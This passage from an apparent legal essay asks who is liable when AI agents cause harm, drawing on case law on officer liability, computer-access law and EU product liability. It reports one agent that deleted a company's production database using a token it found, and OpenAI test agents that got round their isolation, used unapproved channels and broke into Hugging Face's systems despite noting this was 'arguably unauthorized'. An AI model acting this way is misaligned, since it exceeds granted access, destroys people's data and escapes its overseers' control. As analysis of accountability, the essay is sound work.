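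Suppliers are also removing some of these checks. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on its individual and team plans have run in auto mode since 14 August 2026 unless the user had already chosen another default. In auto mode, software screens the agent's actions instead of asking the user each time.

### The PocketOS deletion

An action of this kind occurred in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April, the date given by the AI Incident Database, an agent deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it, using a command that took nine seconds. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Jer Crane, blames Cursor, which makes the coding tool, and Railway, which hosted the data. His post also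 gives enough detail to trace PocketOS's own choices.

Crane had created an access token, a digital key for Railway's systems, to add and remove web addresses. PocketOS kept it in a file. Crane writes that Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete databases, and that PocketOS would never have stored it had it known. *Empty Pockets*, a commentary on the programmers' humour site The Daily WTF, questioned storing the token at all.

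PocketOS then let an agent work where it could read that file. The agent, which used Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, a test copy of the system, when it hit a credential mismatch. It searched for a token, found this one in that file, which was unrelated to the task, and used it to delete a storage volume. No person approved the deletion, and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation.

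The company relied on written instructions to prevent this. Both Cursor's standard instructions and the project's own rules told the agent not to run destructive commands unless asked. Crane now argues that such instructions only advise the model, and that the systems an agent connects to must enforce the limits.

PocketOS had also relied on backups that Railway kept in the same volume as the data. Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

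Railway disputes part of this. In the company's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the widest access possible, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. The narrower tokens restrict an agent to one workspace, project or environment, rather than to one kind of operation such as editing web addresses. A narrower token could have limited where the agent did damage, but might not have stopped it from deleting things there.

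A choice by Railway's own designers mattered as much. Customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same request, the volume was deleted immediately. Railway has since added the delay for programs too. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported that Railway also recovered the data.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. Crane calls this a confession. The list is useful evidence of which rules applied, since Crane confirms that they match the company's settings. But the reply doesn't reliably show why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards to someone who already knew the outcome.

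A court would have fairly little human conduct to examine. Crane clearly contributed, because the agent used a token that Crane had created, and Crane could have kept the token elsewhere or stored a separate backup. Crane's knowledge is disputed. Crane did not know how much access the token gave and did not expect an agent to look for it. But the post lists earlier cases, including one from December 2025, in which Cursor's agents had deleted files or ignored instructions to stop, so the general kind of harm was foreseeable by April 2026.

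Still, Crane was not solely responsible. Railway could have prevented the loss with a delay that it already offered on its website, and Cursor had advertised protection against destructive commands. Blaming only Crane could make the founder what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The investigation did not have to sort out the roles of dozens of employees, but it had to compare one small customer's mistakes with those of two suppliers.

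### Which kinds of control remain

Some forms of control don't depend on how much code the agents write. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers oversee agents in at least four ways: they set limits beforehand, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the result. The first two happen before there is any code to read.

Permissions are the clearest example. The shop's engineer can decide which systems agents may reach as easily for forty agents as for one, and could have capped the number of live payments the new code could make. But the PocketOS case shows that granting access gives a person control only if they know what the access includes.

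Engineers keep control of tests if they decide what the tests must cover. Without reading any code, anyone who understands payments could have required a test checking that a late answer from the bank never causes a second charge. Such tests cover only the dangers somebody thinks of, and they offer little protection if the agents that write the code can weaken them.

The decision to release also remains, and it is mainly useful because it can limit harm from faults nobody has found. If the engineer had sent the change to 1% of customers for the weekend, the shop would have charged about 30 people twice instead of 3,000. An alarm for duplicate payments could have stopped the double charges sooner.

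The engineer can no longer understand every line but can still read selectively. At 400 lines an hour, reading the code that repeats payments and generates reference numbers would take only an hour, if the engineer recognised it as the dangerous part. A large program has many dangerous parts, and someone has to know which they are.

This affects what an injured customer or a prosecutor could prove. The engineer's records might show that nobody limited access, released the change gradually or asked for a test of late answers, all of which bear on whether the engineer took reasonable care. The records would rarely show that the engineer knew about the fault.

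## When does existing law make a person answer for what an agent did?

An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of the law on people who act for others, treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Anyone who wants a remedy for what an agent did must therefore find a person or company that the law holds responsible.

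In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website had misled a passenger about its discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The airline tried to distance itself from the chatbot by treating it as a separate entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and did not rely on vicarious liability.

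Vicarious liability may not help a claimant when an agent wrote the faulty code, because no employee wrote it carelessly. The claimant may have to prove that a person chose, instructed or supervised the agent badly. Courts could decide to treat agents like employees, and the Just Security guide predicts that companies' criminal liability will move in that direction. Until courts do, a company that replaces staff with agents may be harder to sue for carelessness, and the conduct of the person directing the agents matters more.

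### Taking part in the wrong

Limited liability does not shield people who personally commit a wrong, so an engineer who carelessly releases dangerous software can be liable along with the employer.

People can also be liable for a wrong they directed or authorised. California's Supreme Court applied this to company directors in *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986). Frances T. had put up extra outdoor lights because of a run of crime in her housing complex. The residents' association ordered her to disconnect them, and an intruder attacked her the same night. The court let her sue the directors as individuals. It held that directors are liable if they directed or took part in the wrong, or if they knew or should have known of a danger under their control and carelessly failed to act. The claimant must also show that a careful person who knew what the directors knew would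 have acted differently.

A person who directs agents easily meets this test, because setting the task and releasing the result both count as taking part. The online shop's engineer authorised the release that charged 3,000 customers twice, but those customers would probably lose if they sued the engineer for negligence. Whether or not an agent was involved, American and English courts usually refuse compensation for purely financial loss unless the two sides had a contract or some other special relationship, and the customers' contract is with the shop. If the engineer had released the water heater's control software, the scalded child could sue the engineer personally, because the injury was physical.

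English law gives managers extra protection where the company's liability is strict. *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024) concerned two directors of a clothing company that had infringed a trade mark, which a company can do without knowing it. The UK Supreme Court held that directors who bring about such a wrong are liable as accessories only if they knew the essential facts that made it wrongful, and these two did not. If an agent puts a rival's protected logo into a company's app and nobody notices, the company still infringes, but under this rule the director who ordered the app would not be personally liable.

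### Authority to control

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can hold managers liable more easily. Federal courts let it obtain an order against anyone who took part directly in the company's unlawful practice or had the authority to control it. To make that person pay, the FTC must also show that they knew of the deception, were recklessly indifferent to the truth, or suspected a deception and deliberately avoided finding out.

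The FTC used this approach against James Cory Rellas, the chief executive of Drizly, an alcohol delivery company. In 2018 Drizly had given an executive access to its code for a one-day programming event and never withdrawn it. In 2020 an intruder used that executive's account to steal data on about 2.5 million customers. The FTC alleged that Rellas had neither put reasonable security in place nor properly delegated the job. It did not allege that he had managed the account. Under the FTC's 2023 order, he must also set up a security programme at any other business he runs that holds data on more than 25,000 people.

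Rellas and Drizly settled, so no court tested the allegations. Commissioner Christine Wilson objected to naming Rellas, arguing that the agency was substituting its own judgement for a company's about what the chief executive should attend to. That objection is weaker for someone who runs a small company by directing agents, because they have no large organisation to oversee and often nobody else they could have delegated security to. They will also nearly always have authority to control what the company does.

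The FTC regulates business practices, so it would first have to show that the agent's actions were an unfair or deceptive practice by the company. Some experts quoted in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) suggested that the FTC could classify break-ins by agents this way.

### The excuse that the AI acted alone

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred civil defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers individuals as well as companies, and because it includes those who modify or use an AI, it can apply to a person who directs agents.

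Defendants can still use other defences under AB 316, such as disputing causation, arguing that the harm was unforeseeable, or showing that somebody else was partly at fault. The shop's engineer could not defend the double charges by saying that the agent generated a new reference number on its own, but could still argue that no reasonable person would have foreseen such a fault. Defendants can therefore still raise Andreas Matthias's point about unpredictable machines in court, as an argument about foreseeability.

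The European Union has gone further by applying strict liability to software. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and any "natural or legal person" who develops a product as its manufacturer. A freelancer who sells an app written by agents is therefore a manufacturer. If a defect in the app injures someone, damages their property or destroys their personal files, that person can claim compensation from the freelancer without proving carelessness, and the terms of sale cannot exclude the claim.

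Employed engineers are much less exposed to liability, because the manufacturer is normally their employer. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It also doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the customers who were charged twice would get nothing under it.

The directive also makes it risky to keep poor records. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to do so. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely for the court to presume it. A developer who kept no record of what the agents did would have little evidence to rebut either presumption.

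Suppliers' contracts for coding agents leave much of the risk with the customer. In 2025, GitHub's terms for Copilot made customers responsible for their own code, including any suggestions they accepted. Anthropic's commercial terms left customers to decide whether the output suited their purpose and whether a person should review it first. Suppliers also commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees, although many promise to defend business customers against copyright claims.

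These terms bind only the people who agreed to them, so an injured stranger could still sue the supplier. But a small firm that has paid damages to the stranger would usually recover little from the supplier, even if no customer could have expected the agent's behavior.

### Whose access is it?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal hacking law, applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. When an AI agent does this, a court has to decide whose act it was.

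The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered this question in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser whose AI assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise the company's AI products to use its store, and Perplexity declined to make the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

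The Ninth Circuit set that injunction aside on 4 August 2026. It read "whoever" to mean a person and, in a passage quoted by the law firm ZwillGen, described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that "it was the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", with the assistant's help. The court therefore found Amazon unlikely to succeed against Perplexity, and it reached the same result under California's broader computer-access law. It said that law still depends on "the person accessing or causing the access", according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog.

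The ruling helped the supplier, but it is less favorable to people who direct agents. If the agent is only a tool, the user has done whatever they told it to do, and a user who knowingly sends an agent where it is forbidden to go may be the one who breaks the law. That reasoning fits Amazon's case, because the customers had asked the assistant to shop on Amazon, but it does not settle who is liable when an agent enters a system that nobody asked it to enter. Retail Insight Network reported that the judges limited their decision to the facts of the case and set no general rule on liability for agents.

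In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a chief executive personally liable under the same Act for access that his company's software had carried out. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. In 2008 Facebook ordered it to stop collecting data from Facebook's site and tried to block it, but Power continued with its users' permission. The court found that Power broke the Act by continuing after the order. Its chief executive, Steven Vachani, was liable for wrongs that he authorised or directed, because he had controlled the company and promoted the scheme. He knew about the access and knew that Facebook had forbidden it.

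### The Hugging Face incident

Nobody gave such an instruction in the incident that has dominated the debate in 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around those controls, communicated through unapproved channels, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

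Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company found no tampering with its public models. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement and published its account on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

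Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Far fewer humans made the relevant choices, but their knowledge was divided much as it was in the heater company. In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know that the board existed or what it meant, and the evaluations then resumed.

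OpenAI's account could also support an ordinary negligence claim against the company. It had safeguards for its public products that it did not apply to these tests. It also had a system that monitors the models' written reasoning, but did not run it during the tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A claimant could argue that a careful company would have used it. To win against an individual, the claimant would have to identify who decided not to use it, since OpenAI's post names no one, and show that this person should have foreseen the danger.

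Prosecuting anyone under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is much harder. Johnson explains that federal prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. The Act's recklessness provision applies to damage that follows an intentional, unauthorised entry, so it does not cover a person who recklessly lets an agent break in. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands.

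Some agents appeared to recognise the problem. One wrote that what it was doing was "arguably unauthorized" and continued. If an employee had written that, it would be strong evidence of guilty knowledge, but the court has to establish a person's state of mind, and the people at OpenAI did not see the message until later.

At the Senate Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* hearing (2026), Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm suggested taking any of the long reports on the incident and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". Ohm testified that the result would read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

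Ohm's substitution shows both that the conduct was serious and what the law lacks. If employees had broken in, prosecutors could charge them and also the company, because American law attributes to a company the crimes that its staff commit within their jobs and partly for its benefit. When agents break in, no person has committed that crime, so there is no guilty state of mind to attribute to the company or to a supervisor. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm has asked Congress to consider strict liability for the most serious harms, and that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy plan a bill on developers' liability.

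Some lawyers think the existing Act may become easier to apply as incidents accumulate. Elimu Kajunju, an attorney at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company could say it did not know its agents could do this. Kajunju argued that after a second, third or fourth incident, the conduct is at least knowing.

This argument is strong in negligence, where each incident makes the next more foreseeable, but weaker under the Act, which requires intentional access. A person who runs a test knowing that agents sometimes break out is normally reckless, which falls short of intent. Prosecutors might have a stronger case if someone had suspected that a particular group of agents was already inside another company's systems and had deliberately avoided checking, since American courts can treat such wilful blindness as knowledge. In a letter reported by Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging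 Face breach* (2026), Senator Hawley called OpenAI's failure to act more drastically once its researchers knew "reckless". His criticism is not a legal finding, but an individual's knowledge would be easiest to prove in the period between noticing a breach and stopping it.

A civil case will test part of this. On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. Liu reports that the group wants a court order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". OpenAI both made and used the agents, so it cannot blame an outside user, as Perplexity did. The group must still persuade the court that a company "knowingly" accessed systems when none of its staff intended to.

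### When carelessness becomes a crime

A person who tells an agent to commit a crime is no less liable than someone who commits it with any other tool. Federal law treats anyone who wilfully causes a criminal act as if they had committed it directly, and the Just Security guide concludes that using AI leaves a person's criminal liability essentially unchanged.

Complicity applies when one person helps another commit a crime and intends the crime to succeed. It matters mainly where somebody supplies or configures an agent that another human misuses. *Artificial Guilt?* contrasts two cases. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising site, rewrote prostitution advertisements to disguise them and coached the advertisers, and several of its officers were convicted or pleaded guilty. FedEx kept shipping drugs for online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it treated the pharmacies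 like other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. An engineer who builds a general-purpose agent and suspects that some customers misuse it is closer to FedEx, while one who helps a customer remove its safeguards for a fraud is closer to Backpage.

If someone dies, prosecutors may not need to prove intent, because recklessness can be enough for some forms of homicide. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three people died when a Pinto's fuel tank caught fire. Prosecutors argued that Ford's executives knew about the design flaw and put savings first, but the jury acquitted the company. In California, a court convicted Marjorie Knoller of murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. She had ignored repeated warnings and about 30 earlier incidents, and knew that she could not control the dogs. The comparison with agents is imperfect, but someone who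 keeps giving an agent access to dangerous equipment after a series of near misses would be in a position closer to Knoller's than to Ford's.

The 2018 death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, is closer to the situation of someone directing agents. An Uber car was driving itself when it killed her, and the backup driver was streaming a television show. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty. The driver had a clear duty to watch the road and failed to. The same reasoning could lead to charges against an engineer whose job is to supervise agents, but not against the people who decided how many agents one engineer should supervise. Madeleine Elish's concept of the "moral crumple zone" describes this risk.

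Prosecutors have also signalled restraint. Matthew Galeotti, who then led the Justice Department's criminal division, said in August 2025 that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was discussing cryptocurrency software, but added that the law is technology neutral.

### Three people convicted over software

The best-known cases against individual software professionals involve people who knew about the wrongdoing, so prosecutors did not need the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which can hold managers liable even if they did not know. Two of the defendants worked for Volkswagen, which sold more than half a million diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. The software ran the full pollution controls during a test and reduced them on the road.

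James Liang was an engineer on the team that began designing the engine in 2006. He and his colleagues realised that it could not meet American limits as they had hoped, and he helped develop the software that hid this. He later attended meetings at which colleagues assured American regulators that the cars complied. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2016, and a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison and a $200,000 fine.

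Oliver Schmidt, who had managed Volkswagen's environmental office in Michigan, did not design the software that cheated emissions tests. He admitted learning of the deception in the summer of 2015, when regulators were already asking why the cars polluted so much more on the road than in tests. He discussed with colleagues how to answer without revealing it, then concealed it when he met a Californian official. He was sentenced to seven years in prison and fined $400,000, a heavier sentence than the one given to an engineer who had helped build the software.

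Both men worked in a large company, yet prosecutors could trace what they knew through meetings, emails and cooperating colleagues. Someone who wanted an agent to build the same software would have to describe it in writing. If the instruction survived, it would be direct evidence of intent, and there might be no colleague to share the blame.

Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, was convicted over his response to a breach by other people. In November 2016, two hackers told him they had taken data on Uber's customers and drivers, later estimated at about 57 million people. Ten days earlier, he had testified to the FTC, which was investigating Uber's security after a previous breach. Sullivan arranged for Uber to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. He did not tell the FTC about the new breach. In 2022, a jury convicted him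 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means concealing someone else's felony. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in 2025.

The felony Sullivan concealed was the hackers' violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. On appeal, he argued that the agreements had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, but the court rejected this argument. If AI agents had taken the data without any human intending it, there might have been no felony to conceal. An engineer who hid such an incident from a federal investigation could still be guilty of obstruction, because that crime depends on what the engineer knew and did afterwards.

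## What is the responsible corporate officer doctrine, and how has it been used?

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, American prosecutors can convict a manager who had the authority to prevent a violation, even if the manager knew nothing about it. James Liang, Oliver Schmidt and Joe Sullivan, by contrast, all knew about the wrongdoing behind their convictions. The doctrine grew out of two Supreme Court cases on the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US law on the safety of food, medicines, medical devices and cosmetics.

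### Dotterweich and Park

Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, a small company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Prosecutors charged him and the company with shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs. The jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree about the company. An appeals court threw out the conviction because it thought the Act applied to the company as the drug dealer, and to an individual only if he ran the company as his "alter ego".

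In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court restored the conviction by five votes to four. It reasoned that a company can act only through people, and that modern consumers can do little to protect themselves from bad food and medicine. Congress had therefore put the risk on people "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger". Anyone with a "responsible share" in the forbidden transaction could be guilty. The Court refused to list which employees that covered and trusted prosecutors, trial judges and juries to decide sensibly.

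John Park, the defendant in the Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975), ran a much larger organisation. He was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 stores and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about signs of rodents in Acme's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 FDA inspectors found similar conditions in its Baltimore warehouse, and the agency wrote to him again. When inspectors went back in March 1972, the warehouse was cleaner but still held food that rodents had contaminated.

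Acme pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial. He testified that he had delegated sanitation to dependable people. After the second letter, the vice president for legal affairs had told him that the head of the Baltimore division was already correcting the problem, and Park did not think he could have done anything more constructive. Under cross-examination he agreed that the Baltimore problem showed the system "wasn't working perfectly". The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

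An appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury to look for some "wrongful action" by Park himself. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three and restored the conviction.

### What prosecutors have to prove

Since *Park*, prosecutors must prove that a violation occurred, that the officer's position gave them responsibility for the matter and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that they failed to do so. Holding the top job is not enough by itself, but prosecutors do not have to show that the officer took part in the violation or knew about it.

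The officer's failure also establishes causation; the Court called it "a sufficient causal link". This avoids much of the problem of many hands, because a prosecutor needs to identify who had the authority to get the warehouse cleaned, not which of 36,000 employees let the mice in.

Officers can claim as a defense that they were powerless to prevent or correct the violation. If they offer some evidence of this, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that they had the power. The Court accepted that the Act "does not require that which is objectively impossible". It suggested that even if no president could control daily conditions in 874 stores, Park could have dealt with elementary sanitation failures in 16 warehouses.

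The Philadelphia letter weakened Park's argument that he had reasonably relied on his staff. The Court held that the jury could properly hear about the letter because it showed he had notice that his system of delegation did not work. Officers also have a duty to look for violations and set up measures to prevent them, so they cannot defend themselves by saying that nobody told them about a problem.

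A first offence is a misdemeanour with up to a year in prison. The maximum fine for an individual is now $100,000, or $250,000 if someone died. Any later violation is a felony with up to three years in prison, even if the officer again did not intend to deceive.

### Prison for the egg producers

In 2010, contaminated eggs gave about 56,000 Americans salmonella, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Officials traced the outbreak to Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens. Jack DeCoster owned it, and his son Peter was chief operating officer. Tests of the hens and barns had come back positive for salmonella since 2006, increasingly often, but the company had tested its eggs only once before July 2010. FDA inspectors who visited that August found live rodents near the hens and manure piled to the rafters in one building.

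The company pleaded guilty to bribing an inspector, selling mislabelled eggs with intent to defraud, and selling contaminated eggs. The DeCosters pleaded guilty only to the last of these, a misdemeanour. Prosecutors accepted that neither had known the eggs were contaminated, and both men admitted they had the authority to detect and correct the problem. The judge fined each man $100,000 and sentenced him to three months in prison.

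They appealed, arguing that the constitutional right to due process forbids prison for a crime that requires no guilty mind. In *United States v. Austin DeCoster* (2016), a three-judge panel of the Eighth Circuit upheld the sentences by two votes to one, and each judge wrote a separate opinion.

Judge Diana Murphy wrote that the doctrine holds officers responsible for their own failure to prevent a violation, so it is not vicarious liability for an employee's conduct. In her view, Congress could omit the requirement of a guilty mind from a law protecting public health if the penalty was relatively small, and a three-month prison sentence was short enough. She also found that the DeCosters had been negligent, because they knew or should have known of the risks and did too little about them.

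Judge Raymond Gruender agreed that they had been negligent, but he thought *Park* requires prosecutors to prove negligence to convict an officer for a subordinate's violation. Otherwise, someone could go to prison merely for holding a position, which he thought would raise serious constitutional doubts.

Judge Arlen Beam, dissenting, would not have allowed prison even for negligence. The government had conceded that nobody at the company knew the eggs were contaminated, and the federal egg safety rule had taken effect only in July 2010. He also noted that neither defendant in the two Supreme Court cases had gone to prison. Dotterweich received $500 fines on three counts and 60 days' probation, and Park paid $250 in total.

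The Supreme Court declined to hear *DeCoster*, so whether prosecutors must prove negligence remains unsettled. The FDA's staff manual, the *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2021), describes the doctrine as allowing conviction without proof of intent "or even negligence". *DeCoster* is good authority for imprisoning an executive who should have known about a danger, but much weaker authority for imprisoning one who took reasonable care, because two of the three judges found that the DeCosters had not.

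Courts had imposed prison for the same misdemeanour before. In 1943 a federal appeals court upheld a three-month sentence for a company president who had shipped adulterated eggs, and in 2011 a judge in Pennsylvania imposed nine months in *United States v. Higgins*. The defendant in *Higgins* had taken part personally in decisions to run unauthorised clinical trials, so he was much closer to the wrongdoing than the DeCosters were.

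### The Purdue executives

A conviction can harm an officer far more than the sentence does. The D.C. Circuit's *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012) concerned three executives of the Purdue Frederick Company, which sold the painkiller OxyContin. Unnamed employees had marketed the drug, with intent to defraud, as less addictive than other painkillers. The company pleaded guilty to a felony and paid about $600 million. Michael Friedman, Paul Goldenheim and Howard Udell pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour, admitting that they had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the false claims.

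Each received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $5,000 fine. The judge also ordered them to give up a combined $34.5 million or so of their pay. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) then barred them from federal health programmes such as Medicare, which pay for a large share of American medicine. These programmes will not pay for anything a barred person supplies, so a ban can effectively end a career in the industry. HHS first set the ban at 20 years and later cut it to 15, then 12.

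The executives argued that a crime requiring no guilty mind could not be a "misdemeanor relating to fraud", which the law required for the ban. The court disagreed because the company's conduct was fraudulent, even though the executives had not admitted to fraud themselves. But it ruled that the department had not properly explained why it chose 12 years when the normal period was three, and sent that question back.

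### Pollution cases

Congress wrote the doctrine into the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, which both define a "person" whom prosecutors can charge to include "any responsible corporate officer", as the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon notes. Pollution crimes under the Clean Water Act still generally require at least negligence, so the doctrine has less effect there than in food law and mainly identifies who can be held responsible for a violation.

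Courts have read it broadly for that purpose. Thomas Iverson was president and chairman of CH2O, a chemical company whose employees washed drums returned by customers and poured the dirty water into the sewer. According to Feldman's summary of *United States v. Iverson*, he had officially retired shortly before the washing began at its warehouse, but he kept receiving money from the company and giving orders to its staff. The Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction in 1998. In a passage quoted in Venable's *Environmental Crimes Bulletin* (1999), it held that to count as a responsible corporate officer, a person needs only the "authority to exercise control" over the activity causing the pollution, and need not have used it.

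Prosecutors also don't have to rely on job titles. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* defends the conviction of James Hong, who controlled a company and exercised an officer's powers though he was not formally an officer. The Ninth Circuit (2015) rejected a business owner's argument that he was not liable for one discharge because his assistant had physically carried it out. That argument resembles the excuse that an AI agent did it, although there was also ample evidence that this owner knew what he was having people pour into the sewer.

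### How often prosecutors use it

Bill Marler, a lawyer who has spent more than thirty years suing food companies on behalf of people they made ill, has tried to list every American food company and executive the federal government has prosecuted. In a 2026 post on the Marler Blog, he counted eighteen cases in forty years.

That number overstates how often prosecutors have used the doctrine. In seven of the cases they charged only companies, and one of those, Chipotle, paid $25 million under an agreement that let it avoid conviction. In several others they proved intent. Stewart Parnell of the Peanut Corporation of America, for example, was sentenced to 28 years because emails showed that he had knowingly shipped contaminated products. By Marler's descriptions, at least nine people in seven cases were convicted of the misdemeanour that requires no intent, and all nine pleaded guilty.

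| Company and product | Known harm | Individuals | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Farms, melons | 33 deaths, 147 ill | Eric and Ryan Jensen | Five years' probation each, including six months' home detention |
| Quality Egg, eggs | About 56,000 ill | Jack and Peter DeCoster | Three months in prison and a $100,000 fine each |
| Oasis Brands, cheese | One death, five ill | Christian Rivas | 15 months in prison, for this and a felony |
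| Blue Bell, ice cream | Three deaths, ten ill | Paul Kruse | $100,000 fine |
| Kerry, breakfast cereal | 135 ill | Ravi Chermala | Not announced |
| Vulto Creamery, cheese | Two deaths, eight in hospital | Johannes Vulto | Three years' probation and a $100,000 fine |
| Valley Processing, juice | None known | Mary Ann Bliesner | Probation |

Even some of these nine did more than fail to supervise. Rivas had promised the FDA he would stop shipping cheese but kept shipping it. Chermala, who ran quality assurance at Kerry's plant, admitted telling subordinates to withhold information from a customer.

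Eighteen is also too low in other respects, because Marler's list covers only food and so leaves out the Purdue executives and *Higgins*. The list begins more than a decade after *Park*, and it may still be missing other cases, since Marler found that an earlier version had omitted several. The doctrine has therefore led to more than nine convictions, but nothing suggests that the number is large.

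Marler compares the eighteen cases with the CDC's estimate that food poisoning affects 48 million Americans a year and kills 3,000. This exaggerates how much prosecutors overlook, because many of those illnesses begin in home kitchens or have no identifiable source. His list is better evidence of what leads to prison. The Jensens received probation after 33 deaths, while a sales manager who sold mislabelled fish that made nobody ill served eight months in prison. Marler concludes that prosecutors mostly respond to provable lies. The DeCosters are the only people on the list known to have gone to prison for the misdemeanour alone.

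### How the FDA chooses cases

The FDA investigates violations and can recommend a prosecution, but the Department of Justice decides whether to bring it. Under the FDA's manual, staff deciding whether to recommend one consider the official's position, relationship to the violation and authority to correct it. The official need not have known about the violation or taken part in it, but knowledge or participation may be relevant. Staff also consider whether the violation was obvious, serious or widespread, whether it harmed the public or could have, and whether it formed a pattern or followed earlier warnings. Finally, they consider the strength of the evidence and whether the case is a sensible use of the agency's resources.

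These factors do not bind the FDA, and staff can recommend a case that lacks some of them. When the agency first published them in 2011, FDA Law Blog objected in *FDA Finally Releases “Non-binding” Park Doctrine Criteria* (2011) that they were "not really criteria at all". The Department of Justice discloses even less. According to Marler, its current manual covers when federal prosecutors should consult Washington about such a case but not when they should bring charges. Whether an officer faces prosecution therefore depends heavily on officials' judgement, as the Supreme Court accepted in 1943.

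### The 2025 executive order

Federal policy has recently shifted against these prosecutions. On 9 May 2025, President Trump signed an order on "overcriminalization" (Federal Register, 2025). Under the order, strict-liability offences are "generally disfavored", and agencies should consider civil or administrative penalties instead. Prosecutors should focus on people who allegedly knew that their conduct was unlawful. Agencies deciding whether to refer a case should weigh the harm, the defendant's possible gain and expertise in the industry, and any evidence of what the defendant knew about the rule.

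The order does not repeal the misdemeanour or overrule *Park*, and it gives defendants no right they could enforce in court. *Strict Liability in the Crosshairs*, a briefing by the law firm Sidley, advises companies already under investigation to consider asking prosecutors to drop or change charges in light of the order.

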